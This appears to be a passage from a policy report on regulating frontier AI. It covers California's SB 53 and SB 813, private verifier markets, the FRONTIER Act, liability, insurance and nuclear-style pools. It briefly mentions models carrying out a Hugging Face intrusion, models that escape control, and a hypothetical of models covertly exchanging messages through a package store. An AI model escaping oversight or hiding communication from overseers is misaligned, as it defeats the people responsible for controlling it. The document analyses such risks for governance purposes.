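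*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) assesses SB 53 a year after it passed. It explains that the law lets companies design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and lets the state check their claims. The law is meant to produce the evidence that later, perhaps stricter, laws will need. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough detail about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

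The later careers of contributors to *Trust but Verify* also show that the state and the companies it oversees are recruiting from the same small group of experts. After working on it, one writer moved to the California office that receives the incident reports, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI, though none of this is evidence of regulatory capture.

The British government has the best-known testers, at AISI, but no general power to make developers submit models for testing. The governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but AISI still depends on their cooperation. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, and dropped the request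 in October. If British law had required testing at the time, developers would have had to choose between breaking that law, defying the administration and keeping their models out of Britain.

The table compares these arrangements with the two older systems and Salvador's proposal:

| System | Who decides on release | Main evidence | Search for unlisted risks | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
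| US medicines | FDA | Trials in people | Trials can reveal unexpected illnesses | Reports of side effects; withdrawal |
| US aircraft | FAA | Tests for each agreed requirement | Special conditions for unusual features | Inspections; grounding |
| *Certified Safe* (proposal) | Regulator, before training and again before release | Tests for each agreed requirement | Public comment and commissioned studies | Retests, inspections; suspension |
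| US executive order | Developer, sometimes under government pressure | Classified cyber tests | None required | Export controls, as in June 2026 |
| EU AI Act and code | Developer | Its own risk models and tests, reported to the AI Office | Required of the developer | Incident reports; fines; recall |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Its own published framework and assessments | Left to the developer | Incident reports; fines |
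| Britain | Developer | AISI's tests, if the developer shares the model | Left to AISI | No binding duties specific to frontier models |

Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market because the evidence for its safety was too weak. No official in the US federal government, the EU, California or the UK has that general power over frontier models. A developer with equally weak evidence can legally release a model, and the government must then find out what is wrong with it.

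## Private verifiers, liability and insurance

A government can put pressure on developers without having its officials judge each model. It can require developers to hire a private verifier, pay for the harm their models cause, or insure against that harm. Any of these measures might reduce unmodelled risk, or might only change who pays for the harm.

### A market for regulation

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes a market in which licensed private regulators compete to oversee companies. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every company must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which one and switch later. The private regulator writes rules, monitors the company and can fine it. The government audits the results and can take away the licence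 of a regulator whose clients do badly.

Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies that would have to hire such a regulator. He and Hadfield argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry bodies have the skill but no democratic authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. In their scheme, governments choose the goals and private investors pay for better ways of reaching them. Regulators with different methods might also identify different ways AI could cause harm.

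However, developers may choose whichever regulator is easiest to satisfy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade their securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later failed. Hadfield and Clark point out that the law shielded the agencies from liability for their errors and that no government body formally oversaw them. They propose that private regulators face a real threat of losing their licences. They expect this to be manageable because a government might have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and competitors would have a reason to report cheating.

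The threat works well for car accidents, which are common enough to count. Suppose a strict verifier approves only AI models with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster, while a lenient one accepts 1 in 1,000. Each has 20 approved models in use for five years. The chance that the lenient verifier's models cause no disaster in that time is:

**0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90**

It is 0.99 for the strict verifier. So the government will probably see two clean records, and developers will see that one verifier is easier to satisfy.

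For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark would have a group of experts judge whether a verifier's testing justifies "high confidence" that a model cannot help terrorists. This is sensible, but the licence would depend on the experts' ability to tell whether the testing was thorough. Hadfield and Clark also accept that two or three developers would be too few to support competing regulators.

How the government pays verifiers also affects their incentive to improve. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to compare payment schemes. If verifiers earn money only by catching unsafe behaviour, companies learn to behave well when verifiers are watching closely, and the verifiers then have little reason to improve their methods. The paper recommends paying verifiers unless they miss something they should have caught. This would reward verifiers for searching for unlisted dangers, but only if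 somebody eventually discovers what they missed.

### Verification laws in the United States

California adopted a weak version of the idea. Under early drafts of its bill SB 813 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), if a certified model injured someone, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption. The final law, signed on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), gives the state until 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Developers do not have to use one, but those that do can pay their verifier as long as the payment does not depend on the result. A court can consider the audit but need not accept its conclusion.

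The law includes neither compulsory verification nor government-set outcomes, both of which Hadfield and Clark rely on. The software industry group BSA welcomed late amendments that removed a planned safety commission and state minimum standards, but still called the scheme premature. Other states have also been cautious. According to Fathom (2026), which campaigns for private verification, Virginia has ordered a study of it. Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot.

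An Illinois law of July 2026 is the first in any US state to make large AI developers hire independent auditors, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The auditors assess compliance, so they can catch a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but a developer can comply fully with a framework that omits a danger.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, is much closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow it. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, licensed verifiers would also judge whether the safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic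 risk. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of this standard, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report the weaknesses they find.

A verifier would have less reason to look for unexpected risks. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of harm from a model that helps with weapons, commits cyberattacks or serious crimes without human oversight, or escapes control. A verifier that missed a risk nobody could have foreseen would apparently keep its licence. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that a June draft also shielded verifiers from liability, much as the law had shielded the rating agencies. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in committee.

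Verifiers may depend on developers even when they are not lenient. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the California State Senate's website, reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, the company under investigation. METR also relied on a model from the same family as those that carried out the attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either test their own models or choose the outside testers. Such a body would largely remove the incentive to be lenient, though it could spread one set of blind spots to every evaluator it funds.

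### Paying for harms nobody listed

Under ordinary negligence law, an injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A developer that followed a recognised checklist has a good defence, even if the checklist left out the danger. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its model causes, however careful it was.

Suppose a developer could remove a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million accident by spending $2 million a year looking for new routes to harm. The search would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year. If the law requires only that the developer follow a checklist, the developer gains nothing from the search. It may even be worse off, because it can no longer claim ignorance of a danger it has found. Under strict liability, the $2 million search would save the developer an expected $5 million a year in damages, so the developer has a reason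 to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of.

Strict liability can reduce unmodelled risk, but how much depends on what the developer expects to find. A developer that sincerely believes its threat model is complete will not pay to search for missing threats.

Exceptions in the law can also weaken the incentive. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, cover software and do not require victims to prove negligence. By default, though, they excuse a manufacturer if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, which leaves the victims to bear the cost.

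### When the harm exceeds the firm's assets

A firm cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its developer is worth $100 billion:

- Expected harm to society: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year
- Expected cost to the developer: 0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year

A safeguard that removed this danger for $300 million a year would be well worth the cost to society, but the developer would lose $200 million a year by adopting it. Strict liability therefore gives developers the weakest incentive to prevent the worst disasters, including any that left nobody to sue.

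Japan holds nuclear operators strictly liable without any limit, but the owner of the Fukushima plant only had to hold 120 billion yen of cover. The government has since put the cost of the 2011 disaster at over 23 trillion yen, almost 200 times as much, and had to rescue the company.

One remedy is punitive damages, which a court adds to a victim's compensation. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed using them in smaller cases to charge developers for the risk of disasters too large for them to pay for. In the example, the developer escapes $900 million of expected cost a year. Suppose the same weakness also causes a $50 million accident once every 50 years on average. To recover the $900 million a year, a court would have to add $45 billion to the damages for each accident.

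This would restore the developer's incentive, but the court would need a threat model to estimate the probability of the disaster. The award would also be 900 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times. If no smaller accidents come before a disaster, the court never gets the chance to make the developer pay for the risk.

Legislators could also make insurance compulsory. If the developer had to hold $300 billion of cover, a fair premium would be about $300 million a year. The premium and the expected loss of its own assets would together cost the developer $400 million, enough to justify the $300 million safeguard if the insurer lowered the premium to reflect the reduced risk. But insurers might not sell that much cover. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic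 warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to pay. Insurance had not even fully covered the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

### Insurers as gatekeepers

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it. It can inspect the developer, require safeguards, charge less for safer models and refuse to cover dangerous ones. If the law forbids release without insurance, a developer cannot legally release a model that every insurer refuses to cover.

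An insurer needs loss data or a threat model to set a price. Suppose 10,000 companies use customer-service chatbots, and each year 50 of them make claims averaging $200,000. The insurer can charge each company $1,000 plus its own costs and profit, without knowing why the chatbots fail. The claims include failures that nobody listed in a threat model, so loss data captures part of the unmodelled risk.

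No such data exist for catastrophes, so the insurer has to rely on a threat model. In the earlier ransomware example, the highest estimate was about 100 times the lowest, and premiums based on those estimates would vary as much. If several insurers compete, the one that underestimates the danger most will offer the lowest price and win the business. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) calls this the winner's curse and describes compulsory insurance as a way to reduce it.

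An insurer can add a margin to its premiums for routes to harm missing from the threat model. A uniform margin only collects money for unmodelled risk. A lower margin for developers that monitor their models, limit access and can switch a model off quickly also rewards protection against attacks that nobody foresaw, but the insurer must then judge how much each precaution helps. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports a claim by Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to insurers, that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents.

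Many customers may also suffer losses from AI at the same time. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, total claims will usually be between $80 million and $120 million a year. If all the customers use the same model and any failure affects all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. Average claims are $100 million a year in both cases, but a single $10 billion year might bankrupt an insurer that could easily cover the independent losses.

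Insurers have responded mostly by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. They define generative AI broadly, as any trained system that can create content such as text, images or code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. One form excludes bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. By July 2026, more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the forms, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The law firm Lathrop GPM describes some insurers' exclusions as absolute, removing cover whenever AI is involved.

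Jones Day (2026), another law firm, lists cyber, property and directors' liability policies that may still pay for certain AI failures. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, warns that most customers have not checked whether they are covered. A company that wrongly believes it is insured will get no payout after an accident, and has no insurer pressing it to prevent one.

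A few firms sell insurance designed for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and an audit, so it comes closest to acting as a gatekeeper. These products cover ordinary business losses, and insurers will gradually learn from claims what they have overlooked. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) calls for the government to help a larger market develop.

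### The nuclear insurance pools

Nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s. Even pooling their resources, private insurers could offer only $60 million of liability cover for a US reactor. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million from the government and capped the industry's liability at the total. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines.

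The European system also has layers. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention provides for at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states jointly. These layers make victims more likely to receive some compensation, but they mainly determine who pays. A cap on liability can weaken an operator's reason to prevent the largest accidents. Insurers can also exclude the most important dangers, as Japan's private pool did with earthquakes and tsunamis before Fukushima.

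One part of the American nuclear liability system probably does reduce risk. Since 1975, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other large reactors must contribute, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a reason to care how the others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, the owners set up an institute that inspects plants and circulates reports of problems, so that when one plant discovers a fault, the others can check for it. Their shared property insurer takes the institute's ratings into account. US reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the following decades, but government regulation also became stricter, so the institute is not responsible for the whole decline.

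A similar pool would give AI developers a financial reason to examine one another's near misses. The first sign that models were using a package store to exchange messages, for example, would matter to every company that might have to pay for the resulting harm. The members would have to share information with their competitors and agree on what counts as an AI incident, which *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts will cause disputes. The pool also couldn't pay out more than its members' combined assets, so five developers worth $100 billion each could cover only half of a trillion-dollar disaster, even if it bankrupted them all.
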